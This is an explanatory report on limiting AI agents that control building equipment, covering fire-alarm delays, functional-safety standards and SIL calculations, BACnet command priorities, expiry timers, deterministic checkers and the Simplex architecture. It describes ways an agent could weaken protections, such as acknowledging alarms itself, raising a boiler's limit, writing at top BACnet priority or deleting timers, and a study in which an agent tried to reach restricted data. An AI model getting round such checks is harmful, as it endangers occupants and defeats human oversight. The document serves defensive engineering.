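Some fire officials already allow a short investigation before the general alarm. The Minnesota State Fire Marshal's *Delayed and staged evacuations for schools* describes one method, positive alarm sequence. Trained staff have 15 seconds to acknowledge a signal at the panel and then up to 180 seconds to find its cause. Some well-protected buildings can get another 60 seconds. If nobody acknowledges the signal, or nobody resets the system in time, the alarm sounds automatically. The delay also ends at once if someone uses a pull station or, in a building without sprinklers, if a second detector activates.

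It is a good default to evacuate the building if nobody acknowledges a fire detector's signal within 15 seconds. An agent could undermine this default by acknowledging the signal itself. It would answer within a few seconds every time, even at night when nobody was there to investigate, so the time limit would no longer check that a trained person was present. The agent should instead send the investigator the detector's exact location and recent history.

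The delay gives a real fire time to grow. In a common engineering model, a growing fire's heat output rises with the square of time. If a fire has burned for two minutes before detection, another 195 seconds raises its heat output to almost seven times what it was at detection.

States disagree about how much delay to allow. The Indiana State Fire Marshal's *Guidance to Schools for Unplanned Fire Alarms* also allows up to three minutes, after which a school must evacuate unless staff have verified an active shooter. It describes a delay even for manually pulled alarms, which Minnesota excludes. The Tennessee Department of Education's *Fire Alarm Delayed Evacuation Response Guidance* (2024) calls for giving the investigator absolute authority to order an evacuation. The Illinois Office of the State Fire Marshal's *Life Safety and Security Options Related to Fire Alarm Activation in Illinois*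 (2018) discourages modifying alarms in any way beyond what the codes permit, even given the risk of an attack.

In their guidance, officials in Minnesota, Indiana and Tennessee accept a short delay under strict conditions. But the guidance doesn't include results from schools that adopted one, such as how many needless evacuations they avoided or how late they discovered real fires. It therefore offers little support for letting an agent run the delay, particularly since all three states assign the investigation to trained people who can go and look.

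### What an agent may do in an emergency

An agent should be free to take steps that bring help or warn people sooner, but it should have no way to weaken a protection that already works.

| Act | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Call staff, guards or the fire service | Yes | A mistaken call usually costs a few minutes |
| Add information, such as which detectors have tripped | Yes | People can check it against the panel |
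| Start an alarm | Yes, within limits | A mistake usually costs one evacuation |
| Silence or reset an alarm | No | People may stay in a burning building |
| Acknowledge or delay an alarm | No | The fire grows while people wait |
| Bypass a detector or door release | No | The fault may stay hidden until a fire |
| Discharge suppressant | No | The gas can kill |

The agent's ability to start an alarm should be limited because an alarm can send people towards danger, as happened at Parkland. Too many alarms would also make people less likely to believe any of them. If the agent added four false alarms a year to the existing two, only about one alarm in 300 would be real. So the agent should normally call a person first and start the alarm itself only if nobody answers quickly.

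Suppose three people on the fourth floor report smoke, but no detector has tripped. The agent should tell them to leave and use the pull station on the way. At the same time, it should call the guard and the fire service. If the guard doesn't answer within 30 seconds, the agent could start the alarm.

The office's agent can't start an alarm yet, because it can only read the fire panel. An engineer could add a one-way relay, approved for use with the panel, that lets the agent start an alarm but not silence one. The standards for safety functions would then help determine how reliable the relay has to be.

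The contractor should no longer have broad write access to the locks. The agent can still schedule entry for a tenant on a Saturday through software that rejects any command affecting the way out. If a technician has disabled a detector for maintenance, the agent can remind somebody to turn it back on.

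## What the standards for safety instrumented systems require

The gas boiler in the ten-storey office has a high-limit switch that shuts off the burner if the water gets too hot. The switch carries out a safety function, an action that brings equipment to a safe state when a dangerous condition arises. A refinery can have hundreds of these functions, and its engineers put them in a safety instrumented system, which has sensors, logic and actuators separate from those used for ordinary control.

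Two international standards describe how to design safety instrumented systems and how reliable they must be. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety functions in any industry. IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industry, which includes refineries, chemical plants and paper mills. Although neither standard was written for office buildings, their method can also be used on an office boiler to show how much protection would remain if an agent made a serious mistake.

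### Standards for building equipment

Most safety equipment in an office follows either fire rules, such as NFPA 72 and BS 7273-4, or product standards. The IEC 60730 series, for example, covers thermostats, burner controls and temperature limiters, and sorts control software into three classes by how much safety depends on it. A manufacturer tests a limit switch against its product standard, and the installer follows the manufacturer's instructions. Usually nobody calculates a failure probability for the particular building.

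IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, gives general requirements for safety functions that no product or industry standard covers. These requirements might apply to the relay proposed earlier for starting a fire alarm, because its approval for use with the fire panel doesn't cover the language model's decision to operate it. If the building's fire protection is adequate without the agent, nobody has to prove how reliably the agent would raise the alarm. The engineer mainly has to make sure that a broken relay can't silence or disable the panel.

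### The safety life cycle

IEC 61508 follows a safety function through 16 phases, from the first idea to the removal of the equipment. For the boiler, they come down to six tasks:

1. Find out what could overheat the water, how often, and how badly it could hurt people.
2. Specify the safety function exactly, for example "stop the burner within five seconds when the water reaches 95 °C".
3. Decide how much of the risk each safeguard has to remove.
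4. Build the safeguards and show by testing that they meet the specification.
5. Test and repair them for as long as the boiler runs.
6. Before any change, go back to the earliest task that it affects.

Giving an agent write access to an existing boiler is a change that affects the first task, because the agent is a new possible cause of overheating. IEC also requires the hazard analysis to cover malicious and unauthorised acts, and sets minimum levels of independence for the people who check the work. The contractor who installed the office's agent therefore shouldn't be the only one to judge whether its access is safe.

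ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, ranks safer design first among the ways of reducing risk, followed by protective devices and then information for users. By the same logic, an engineer should remove the agent's access to the boiler's safety settings before considering an extra cut-off. An instruction in the agent's prompt to leave those settings alone is the weakest measure.

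### Safety integrity levels

The third task sets a reliability target for each safety function, called its safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, the target is the average probability that it fails when needed. For one that acts more often or continuously, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Failures when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
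|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Maintenance affects these figures as much as the equipment does. Suppose limit switches of the office's type break unnoticed once in 50 years on average, and somebody tests the switch every year. A break then goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the switch is broken for half a year in every 50 and fails about once in 100 demands, which is at the better end of SIL 1. If somebody tests it only every five years, it fails about once in 20 demands.

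To meet a safety integrity level (SIL), a function must have a low enough probability of failure and satisfy requirements for backup components and design quality. The worst-designed device in the chain limits the SIL of the whole function. The IEC standards don't prescribe a SIL for any particular function, so the engineer has to derive it from the risk.

### Random and systematic failures

The limit switch can fail because a contact has corroded or because somebody specified 130 °C when the boiler needed 95 °C. Corrosion is a random failure. It happens to individual switches at unpredictable times, but engineers can estimate its rate from records of many similar switches. The wrong temperature is a systematic failure. It has a definite cause and recurs in every copy until somebody corrects the design or procedure, so a second switch with the same wrong setting adds no protection.

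The standards require engineers to show that the probability of random faults stays below a limit, and to use prescribed development methods to avoid systematic errors (*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, 2024).

Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic, meaning that they come from mistakes in how it was specified, designed or maintained. The IEC accepts that engineers generally can't estimate the probability of such failures, but its standard lets them claim that a function meets its target if they have satisfied all the requirements, including those for specifying, reviewing and testing the software. A safety integrity level (SIL) for software is therefore largely a judgement about how it was developed, and a low error rate in a trial can't replace evidence that the development met the requirements.

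### Why a language model cannot now earn a SIL

Achieving a safety integrity level (SIL) usually starts with a complete specification, because a tester needs to know the right output for every relevant input. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from its training data instead, and ISO/IEC lists the lack of a specification written in advance among the main problems in verifying AI. An engineer could write one for a narrow task, such as stopping the burner at 95 °C, but a simple switch can do that. Nobody can completely specify the tasks that need a language model, such as working out what a tenant's message means.

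Version changes are another obstacle. A provider may update a hosted model every few months, and a new prompt, tool or stored memory can change an agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same. ISO/IEC warns that continuous improvement undermines verification because the system's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. According to IEC (2026), the coming edition of IEC 61508's software part adds requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. An owner could freeze a model that runs inside the building, which would solve the version problem but wouldn't supply the missing specification.

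A single failure probability is also unsuitable for describing a language model's failures, because the chance of an error depends heavily on the situation. This is true even though the model's output can vary between runs, which makes its errors look random. If stuck water sensors cause most overheats and the model always accepts a stuck sensor's reading, it will fail in most of the cases where the boiler needs protection, even if its average error rate is low.

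IEC 61508 also lets engineers rely in some cases on a record of successful past use, which must cover the same version doing the same job in similar conditions. If 100 identical buildings each had one real overheat a year and the provider replaced the model every six months, each version would face about 50 overheats before it was replaced.

Buyers should look closely at any AI product advertised with a safety integrity level (SIL). IEC allows a SIL for the hardware that runs an AI model even when the standard doesn't cover the model, so a computer can be reliable enough for SIL 2 and still run a model that gives the wrong command.

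### What ordinary control can claim

IEC 61511 limits how much engineers may rely on even conventional controllers. Unless they have built an ordinary control system to the safety standard, they may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). If they count it as a safeguard, they may claim that it reduces a risk by a factor of ten at most, and it must be independent of whatever caused the problem.

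Suppose a separate controller in the office turns the burner down whenever the water passes 85 °C. If the agent can't reach that controller, an engineer could assume that the controller stops nine out of ten overheats. The engineer couldn't assume a higher rate without the full safety process, even if the controller did better in a trial.

The factor of ten is a ceiling for conventional equipment with well-understood failures, so it doesn't justify giving an agent the same credit. An agent that caused an overheat by misreading the boiler's state can't count as the safeguard against it, because the agent is likely to misread the overheat too.

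### Counting the boiler's protection layers

A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop a hazard even if the other safeguards fail. Engineers in the process industry often use layer of protection analysis, which multiplies how often something goes wrong by the probability that each layer fails.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent overheats the office boiler once a year, that the limit switch fails once in 100 demands, and that so does the relief valve, which lets out water or steam when the pressure gets too high. If the two safeguards fail independently, the accident rate is 1 × 1/100 × 1/100 per year, or one accident in 10,000 years.

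If the limit is instead a value on the network that the agent can change, the switch no longer counts as a layer, because the same mistake that overheats the water may also disable the switch. The accident rate becomes 1 × 1/100, or one in 100 years, even though the switch's hardware is the same.

Removing the layer completely isn't too harsh, even though the agent wouldn't raise the limit every time, because the two errors are likely to occur together. If the agent wrongly believes that the boiler can run at 120 °C, it may also raise the limit to allow that temperature. Even if it did so in only one overheat out of five, accidents would happen about once every 480 years, 20 times as often as with a switch that the agent can't change.

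| Situation | Overheats | Layers that count | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller, at the best rate IEC 61511 lets engineers assume | 1 in 11 years | Switch and valve | 1 in about 114,000 years |
| Agent cannot change the limit | 1 a year | Switch and valve | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Agent cannot change the limit but causes more overheats | 5 a year | Switch and valve | 1 in 2,000 years |
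| Agent can change the limit | 1 a year | Valve only | 1 in 100 years |
| Agent can change the limit and causes more overheats | 5 a year | Valve only | 1 in 20 years |

The third row shows that an agent can raise the risk without touching any safeguard, because each overheat is another chance for both layers to fail. (The multiplication overstates the increase somewhat when overheats come more often than inspections, because the first overheat after a switch breaks can reveal the fault.) Frequent trips may also tempt somebody to bypass the switch. An engineer should therefore count how often the agent triggers each protection, even when every trip ends safely.

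The layers also have to be independent. If a contractor skips the annual service, both the switch and the valve may stop working without anyone noticing. If a shared cause disabled both in one out of 1,000 overheats, the accident rate in the second row would rise from one in 10,000 years to about one in 900 years.

The owner then compares the result with the accident rate they are willing to accept, subject to any legal minimum. If they accept one accident in 100,000 years, the boiler in the second row needs ten times more protection. Either an independent cut-off that meets SIL 1 or the separate controller described above would provide it. If the agent can change the limit, the gap is a factor of 1,000, which requires a cut-off at the strictest end of SIL 2. Removing the agent's access to the limit costs much less and closes most of that gap.

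### How TR 5469 classifies AI in and around safety functions

Older guidance on AI mostly left safety to conventional devices. *AI at work* (2021), a review of standards for workplace AI, noted that a 2020 ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI simply recommended classic safety functions, such as light barriers, for safety-critical tasks. TR 5469, published in January 2024, also covers AI inside the safety function, but it is guidance and sets no requirements. In it, ISO/IEC acknowledges that mature safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it.

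The report sorts AI by its role and by how well engineers can verify it. *BIS's IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), the identical Indian edition of the report, defines six usage levels. The examples in the table apply these levels to the office.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A model decides when to stop the burner |
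| A2 | Part of a safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A model checks the limit switch's sensor for faults |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety system, whose resulting function can decide automatically | A model writes the burner cut-off program |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A model looks for gaps in the test plan |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The agent's set points change how often the limit switch trips |
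| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough not to affect it | The agent reads a copy of the fire panel's data |

There are also three technology classes. Engineers can develop and check class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No known methods are enough to establish the required properties of class III technology. BIS gives deep learning models, which include language models, as likely examples of class II or III. A general-purpose language model deciding when to stop a burner currently looks like class III because the specification is missing.

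KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article by German workplace-safety experts about a draft of the report, criticised the usage levels for not reflecting how dangerous the application is. It also criticised the classes for depending on whether a technology complies with safety standards, although the report exists because those standards don't address AI. The published definitions still have both weaknesses. An engineer can use the levels to find where an agent might affect a safety function, but still needs the boiler calculation to find out how much that matters.

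Assigning a level can also be harder than it looks. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a system for ships refuelling with hydrogen. Two AI models estimate the size of a leak and predict where the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown system closes the valves when the gas reaches a flammable concentration, whatever the models predict. Flehmig and colleagues classify the AI as level D because it has no part in the shutdown.

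The separation is sound, but the classification is debatable. The early warning is meant to let operators avoid an emergency shutdown, so it changes how often the shutdown system has to act. TR 5469 gives this effect as its example of level C. A false reassurance could also lead operators to wait when they could have stopped the leak, so that the shutdown system has to act later.

The office's agent is at level C for the same reason, even without access to the limit switch. If it could change the limit, it would effectively decide when the safety function acts, which is closer to level A1. It would reach level D for the boiler only if it could no longer influence the water temperature, or if fixed bounds kept its mistakes from triggering the switch.

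### The next editions

TR 5469 is due to have a more formal successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which keeps the title *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Comments on the draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft and wrote that no standard yet covered AI in safety-critical systems. According to BSI, the British standards body, experts in AI and functional safety are writing the series together.

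The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 remains in force until the third edition is published. Voting on the first part of the new edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects the edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). For the process industry, the current version of IEC 61511's main part dates from 2016, with an amendment from 2017 (IEC, 2026).

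The new edition of IEC 61508 will cover AI in more detail, but it is unlikely to provide a way for a language model to comply. The 2025 draft applied to class I software, and to class II only together with TS 22440. It did not apply to class III. Even if an engineer could show that a model belonged in class II, they would still need the finished TS 22440 to apply the standard.

### What nine national agencies advise

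In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance uses a NIST definition that includes building management systems, fire control systems and physical access control, so it covers all the systems in the office.

The guidance's advice that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions is expert judgement about the technology in general. The guidance reports no tests of building agents.

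This advice doesn't rule out an agent that adjusts comfort temperatures, and other parts of the guidance describe how to limit one. Owners should restrict active AI control without human involvement and keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They should set thresholds for switching back, so that nobody has to decide during a failure whether the agent is performing badly enough. The agencies also recommend logging the AI's actions under its own identity. In the office, this would let an engineer see whether the agent or a person lowered the boiler's set point last week.

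The advice on supplier contracts is that vendors should disclose which AI features a product contains, and the owner should control when those features are on. Otherwise, a software update could add an agent to a building controller that the owner had assessed as conventional equipment.

The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital is more likely than an ordinary office to count as critical infrastructure. But a stair door works the same way in both buildings, so an office owner has little reason to set a lower standard for safety decisions.

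### Safety components in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these distinctions into law. It defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a gas appliance, and that needs a third-party assessment before sale. An AI model that controlled the boiler's flame safeguard could be high-risk under this rule.

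AI can also be high-risk under the Act if it is intended as a safety component in managing critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The introductory text gives fire alarm control in cloud computing centres as an example. An office boiler is probably not critical infrastructure, but a district heating network may be.

An agent that only chooses comfort temperatures is probably outside both groups. The office's agent is harder to classify. Nobody intended it as a safety device, but it has write access to locks, so its failure could endanger people, which fits the second half of the definition. Whether it is high-risk then depends on the product or infrastructure it belongs to. *Self-Service or Not* (2026), a study of practitioners classifying AI systems under the Act, concluded that the task requires far more legal and technical knowledge than most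 of them can be expected to have. An owner with an agent near locks, lifts or burners should get legal advice.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, logs, human oversight and evidence of accuracy and robustness. As adopted, it applied these duties to the infrastructure group from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Owners can find the dates in force in the latest consolidated text.

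### Could a model do better than a tired operator?

Applying the standards to a language model means comparing it with a well-designed safety system, but at three in the morning the alternative may be one guard who has been awake for 20 hours. People miss alarms, misread screens and forget procedures. Language models don't get tired, and they have improved quickly, so a current model might well respond better than that guard. If so, a rule against using models in safety decisions could lead to deaths.

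This is a good argument for letting a model monitor the building, but a weaker one for letting it control equipment. Suppose ordinary controls overheat the boiler once in ten years, and the operator misses one in ten of these events. The limit switch then has to act about once a century. If a model that missed only one in 100 could monitor the boiler and raise the alarm but not control it, the switch would have to act about once in 1,000 years. If the model also controlled the boiler and caused one overheat a year that it failed to detect, the switch would have to act about once a year, 100 times as often as with the operator.

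A better model also doesn't remove the need for the switch, which acts without waiting for the operator or the model. How much protection an engineer can credit to an operator depends largely on how much time and information the operator has.

None of the building trials described earlier compared a model with an operator in an emergency. A fair comparison would give both the same alarms, sensor faults and time limits, and would include operators on night shifts. It would have to report results for each hazard separately, since a model could do better than operators on average but worse in fires. It would also have to count the emergencies the model caused as well as those it handled well.

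*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measures that could contribute to a safety analysis, including how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation before risky ones, and whether people can interrupt it. For the boiler, an engineer could record how often the agent tries to exceed the permitted water temperature and whether it stops when an operator tells it to.

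These results could support a safety integrity level (SIL) only if they covered a defined safety function, a fixed version of the whole agent, and enough realistic emergencies to support the claimed failure rate. Someone independent of the supplier would have to review them, and the owner would need a procedure for repeating the tests after each change. The engineer would also have to show that the agent doesn't share sensors, a network or a power supply with the safeguards it is supposed to back up.

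## Technical limits on what an agent can command

An engineer can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes without making the agent more reliable. Most buildings already have one such limit in BACnet, the protocol that the office's agent uses to read and write points. Several people and programs can command the same damper over BACnet, and the highest-ranked command takes effect.

### Sixteen levels of priority

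A BACnet output, such as a damper's position, has 16 slots for commands, ranked from slot 1 (highest priority) to slot 16 (lowest). The damper follows the value in the highest-priority slot that isn't empty. If all the slots are empty, it uses a stored value, Relinquish_Default, according to the OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization*. A sender empties its slot by writing NULL. If a sender doesn't state a priority, the command goes into slot 16, according to *Command prioritization*, a manual from the controller maker Beckhoff.

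The standard suggests uses for some levels and leaves the rest to each building.

| Level | Use |
|---|---|
| 1 | Manual life safety |
| 2 | Automatic life safety |
| 5 | Critical equipment |
| 6 | Minimum on and off times |
| 8 | Manual operator |
| 16 | Commands with no stated level |

Level 6 keeps motors from starting and stopping too often, and it overrides even an operator's commands. If the agent commands a fan to stop one minute after it started, the fan may keep running until its minimum run time is up.

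Suppose the office's agent writes at level 12 and the ordinary control program at level 16. It is 5 °C outside, the return air is 21 °C, and the damper's position equals the share of outdoor air. The ordinary program holds the damper at 50%, which gives mixed air at 13 °C. After a crowded meeting, the agent opens the damper further to bring in more fresh air.

| Time | Event | Level in control | Damper |
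|---|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | Ordinary program holds 50% | 16 | 50% |
| 14:00 | Agent writes 70% | 12 | 70% |
| 14:10 | Technician writes 25% | 8 | 25% |
| 14:20 | Supply fan fails, and its protection closes the damper | 5 | 0% |
| 14:40 | Fan restarts, and the protection releases its slot | 8 | 25% |
| 15:00 | Technician releases the damper | 12 | 70% |

The technician and the fan protection can both override the agent, and the agent may not detect it. If it writes 80% at 14:15, the network accepts the command and stores it in slot 12, but the damper stays at 25%. Some lighting commands are even more misleading, because under an addendum to the standard, a command to toggle a light counts as successful even if a higher priority level is in control and the device has changed nothing (ASHRAE, 2024). So when the agent reads a point back, it should also check which level the value came from.

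The agent also needs its own level. When two senders share a level, the latest command takes effect and either sender can release it, according to Chipkin's *BACnet*, a software vendor's support note. If the agent shared level 8 with the technician, it could overwrite the 25% or release it by mistake.

A priority is a number in a message, so an agent with unrestricted access could write at level 1 and override everyone else. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* describes management software in which a user's privileges determine which levels they can command or release, but those privileges don't restrict a program that writes to the network by another route. The engineer therefore has to set the level in the software that sends the agent's commands. VOLTTRON, an open-source platform for building control, has a setting for this, and the sample in its *BACnet Driver* sets the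 minimum priority number to 10.

### Commands that outlast the agent

In the last row of the table, the damper returns to 70% because the agent's command was still in slot 12. If the agent had crashed at 14:05, the damper would still return to 70% at 15:00 and stay there.

At first this only wastes heat, because the mixed air is 9.8 °C instead of 13 °C. Suppose it is −10 °C outside when the fans start the next morning. The ordinary program now calls for 26% outdoor air, which would give 13 °C, but it is still overridden by the 70% command at level 12, left by a program that stopped running the day before. The mixed air is therefore −0.7 °C. The freezestat should trip and protect the coil, which would leave the floor without ventilation.

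An expiry time prevents a crashed agent's old command from taking effect later. Suppose the agent has to renew each command every five minutes, and the damper's controller empties slot 12, which holds the agent's command, if 15 minutes pass without a renewal. The agent renews at 14:05 and crashes. The slot empties at 14:20, so when the technician releases the damper at 15:00, it follows the ordinary program.

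The engineer can calculate a safe expiry time. If the outdoor temperature falls by 3 °C an hour and the damper is stuck at 70%, the mixed air takes a little over three hours to cool to the freezestat's 3 °C setpoint. An expiry time of fifteen minutes is well within that, and it is long enough to allow for a slow answer or a brief network fault, so control of the damper doesn't keep switching between the agent and the ordinary program.

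Another method is a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows the agent is still running. VOLTTRON's *Actuator Agent* describes one that alternates between 1 and 0, every 60 seconds by default. If the damper's controller releases the agent's command after three missed signals, it does so about three minutes after the last signal it received. The building's own controllers have to be programmed to do this. VOLTTRON's *Heartbeat Signal* says only that a device should "ideally" resume normal operation when the signal stops.

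That heartbeat shows that the platform is running, but not that the agent is. The language model could be stuck on a request for an hour while the software around it keeps sending 1 and 0. Sending the signal only when the agent completes a cycle would be better. Even then, a working agent might forget that it opened the damper for a meeting, so the office should also give commands an expiry time and require the agent to check that the reason for a command still holds before renewing it.

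Some points have no slots. According to Siemens, a new command to such a point overwrites the old value, so there is nothing to release. If the boiler's set point works this way, the software that sends the agent's commands has to store the previous value and restore it when the agent's time runs out. That software needs to run separately from the agent, or one crash could stop both.

### What recent BACnet editions provide

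BACnet has had a standard way to make commands expire since December 2014, when ASHRAE approved the Timer object. A timer counts down and can write chosen values to other points when it reaches zero. Chipkin's *What the Timer Object Is*, which describes the 2024 edition, lists clearing an override among its uses. For the damper, the timer would start at 900 seconds, restart at each renewal and write NULL at level 12 when it expired. It should run in the damper's own controller, because a timer elsewhere couldn't release the command if the network failed.

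ASHRAE (2020) confirmed in an official interpretation that the standard doesn't specify what a timer does when somebody deletes it. Deleting a running timer could therefore leave the agent's command in place permanently, so the agent shouldn't be able to delete or reconfigure timers.

ASHRAE also approved properties in 2014 that record where a value came from. They can help an operator find out why a damper is at 70%, but Last_Command_Time is easy to misread because it records the latest change, including a release, as ASHRAE (2020) clarified in a list of corrections. After the technician's release, it would show 15:00, even though the agent wrote the 70% an hour earlier. A separate list, called Command_Time_Array in ASHRAE's *IC 135-2020-32*, holds a time for each slot.

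The 2024 edition added authentication and authorisation, which let a device check who is sending a command and what the sender may do (ASHRAE, 2024). This is a much firmer limit than an agreed priority number, but a new edition doesn't change controllers that are already installed. ASHRAE's *Changes since the Last Publication* reports that the protocol's revision number rose from 22 in the 2020 edition to 31 in the 2024 edition. An engineer can use this number to rule out older devices, but still has to check which features the manufacturer included in newer ones.

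Commands can also disappear too soon. Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* describes devices that empty every slot when they restart. Suppose the technician had limited the damper to 25% because the heating valve was broken. A brief power cut would erase that limit, and the agent's next renewal would open the damper to 70%. After a device restarts, an agent should stop and check for lost overrides.

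Some management software can rewrite values at intervals to deal with such restarts. Schneider Electric's *Is there a setting that will retransmit a BACnet point* describes a product in which this option is off by default, and gives ten minutes as an example interval. If the software rewrote the agent's last value every ten minutes and each write counted as a renewal, the damper command's 15-minute timer would never run out. Only the agent's own renewals should restart the timer.

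### Permitted points, ranges and rates

Priorities determine which command wins, but they don't stop the agent from sending a bad one when nobody else is commanding the equipment. The simplest protection is to let the agent write only to points on an approved list. In the office, the list could include room set points and the boiler's water temperature. It should leave out locks, freezestats, timers and Relinquish_Default, because an agent that can change the default can also change what happens after it crashes.

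Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, gave an agent a restricted set of tools and a temporary access token that the user could revoke at any moment, and they connected no critical devices. When they asked the agent for information from restricted parts of the system, it tried to get it with the tools it had and failed. If the only limit had been an instruction in the prompt, the agent might have succeeded.

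Their results also suggest that limits matter most when something has already gone wrong. They tested whether six models issued the right commands and no unnecessary ones. On ordinary requests involving several devices, the best score was about 90%. On failures such as power cuts and conflicting sensor readings, no model averaged above 49%. The failure test had only 25 cases. It also didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap may be smaller now.

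Each permitted point also needs a range, which often has to change with conditions. To keep mixed air at 8 °C or above, the damper can open to 81% when it is 5 °C outside but only to 42% at −10 °C. A fixed limit of 42% would be safe at both temperatures, but it would block the agent's reasonable 70% opening after the meeting. A limit that follows the outdoor temperature allows more, but if the temperature sensor sticks at 5 °C, the agent can open the damper to 81% on a freezing morning.

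A rate limit gives people time to notice a mistake. If the agent can lower a room's set point by only 1 °C an hour, going from 21 °C to 16 °C takes five hours, and somebody will probably complain before then. The limit has to cap the total change per hour rather than the change per request, or the agent could make five 1 °C reductions within a minute. It also shouldn't slow down a return to the default, which may be urgent.

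### A checker between the agent and the equipment

An ordinary program can enforce all these limits. Engineers call it deterministic because the same request in the same conditions always gets the same answer, which makes it possible to test thoroughly. In the office it would work in this order:

1. Reject any request that is badly formatted or names a point that isn't on the list.
2. Reject everything if the fire panel reports an alarm.
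3. Compare the value with the permitted range and rate for current conditions.
4. Write the value at level 12 with an expiry time.
5. Read the point back and report the result to the agent.

Rejecting a bad value is usually better than moving it to the nearest permitted one, because a value far outside the range suggests that the agent has misunderstood something. Suppose a room is at 21 °C and the agent sends it 68, meaning 68 °F (20 °C), but the point is in Celsius and its range is 19 °C to 23 °C. A checker that corrected the value would heat the room to 23 °C, while one that rejected it would leave the room at 21 °C. Several rejections in a row are a good reason to hand control to the fallback controller.

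A sudden handover can also cause problems. The damper example assumes that the ordinary program calculates the damper's position directly from the temperatures. Many controllers instead use PID loops, which respond partly to the error built up over time. While the agent holds the damper at 70%, such a loop measures air at 9.8 °C, below its 13 °C target, and signals the damper to close. Because the damper doesn't move, the error builds up until the loop's output reaches its minimum, say 20%. When the agent's command expires, the damper jumps from 70% to 20%, and the mixed air warms from 9.8 °C to nearly 18 °C. The usual remedy is to have the loop track the damper's actual position while something else is in control, so that it starts from 70% and moves gradually to 50% when it takes over.

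In VOLTTRON, when a more important task interrupts a running one, the interrupted task normally keeps its access for another 60 seconds, according to *Source code for actuator.agent*. This grace period helps a program that needs to shut something down in the right order. But a malfunctioning agent could use it to send more bad commands, so its grace period should be zero.

### The Simplex architecture

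ThermoLLM's checker, described earlier, switches to a fallback controller when the model's answer is malformed or out of range. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, switches based on the equipment's condition instead. A complex controller runs the equipment while a monitor tracks its condition, and a simple, trusted controller takes over before the equipment reaches a point from which it could no longer be kept safe. This design is attractive for language models because nobody has to prove that the complex controller is correct.

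The monitor has to switch to the simple controller well before the danger point because that controller needs time to work. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the server room must stay below 35 °C and can warm by 5 °C a minute without cooling. If the monitor checks every 30 seconds and the cooling takes two minutes to stop the rise, the room could warm by another 12.5 °C, so the monitor has to switch at 22.5 °C. If the room normally runs at 22 °C, the agent has only about half a degree to work with, and there is little point in letting it control the room.

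An ordinary office is much easier. If the lowest acceptable temperature is 16 °C and the heating takes an hour to stop the temperature from falling, the monitor can wait until about 17 °C before intervening, even when it is −5 °C outside, which gives the agent four degrees to experiment in.

The main difficulty is that somebody has to know the safe region in advance. The region can also change without anyone touching the controls. If a tenant doubles the number of servers, the room could warm by 25 °C before the cooling caught up. The switching temperature would then drop to an impossible 10 °C, but the monitor would still be using 22.5 °C. The engineer needs to recalculate the region whenever a room's equipment or use changes.

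Simplex is also designed for dangers that develop gradually and that a sensor can measure. Neither condition holds for a lock, where a single command can let in an intruder. For doors, it's safer to rely on the list of permitted points.

### Google DeepMind's cooling system

In 2018 Google let an AI system control the cooling of its data centres directly, and applied several of these limits together. The system used neural networks trained on data-centre data, not a language model. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), an earlier version had given operators recommendations since 2016. The operators learned from the recommendations, but carrying them out took too much effort, and they asked whether the system could act by itself.

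Every five minutes, the system took readings from the cooling equipment and predicted how different actions would affect energy use, according to ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI*. It then applied the limits in sequence:

- It estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence, as DataCentreNews UK reported.
- It checked the chosen action against safety constraints that the operators had written.
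- It sent the instruction from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own constraints, as MediaPost's *Google Lets AI Run Data Cooling System For Search, Gmail, YouTube* describes.

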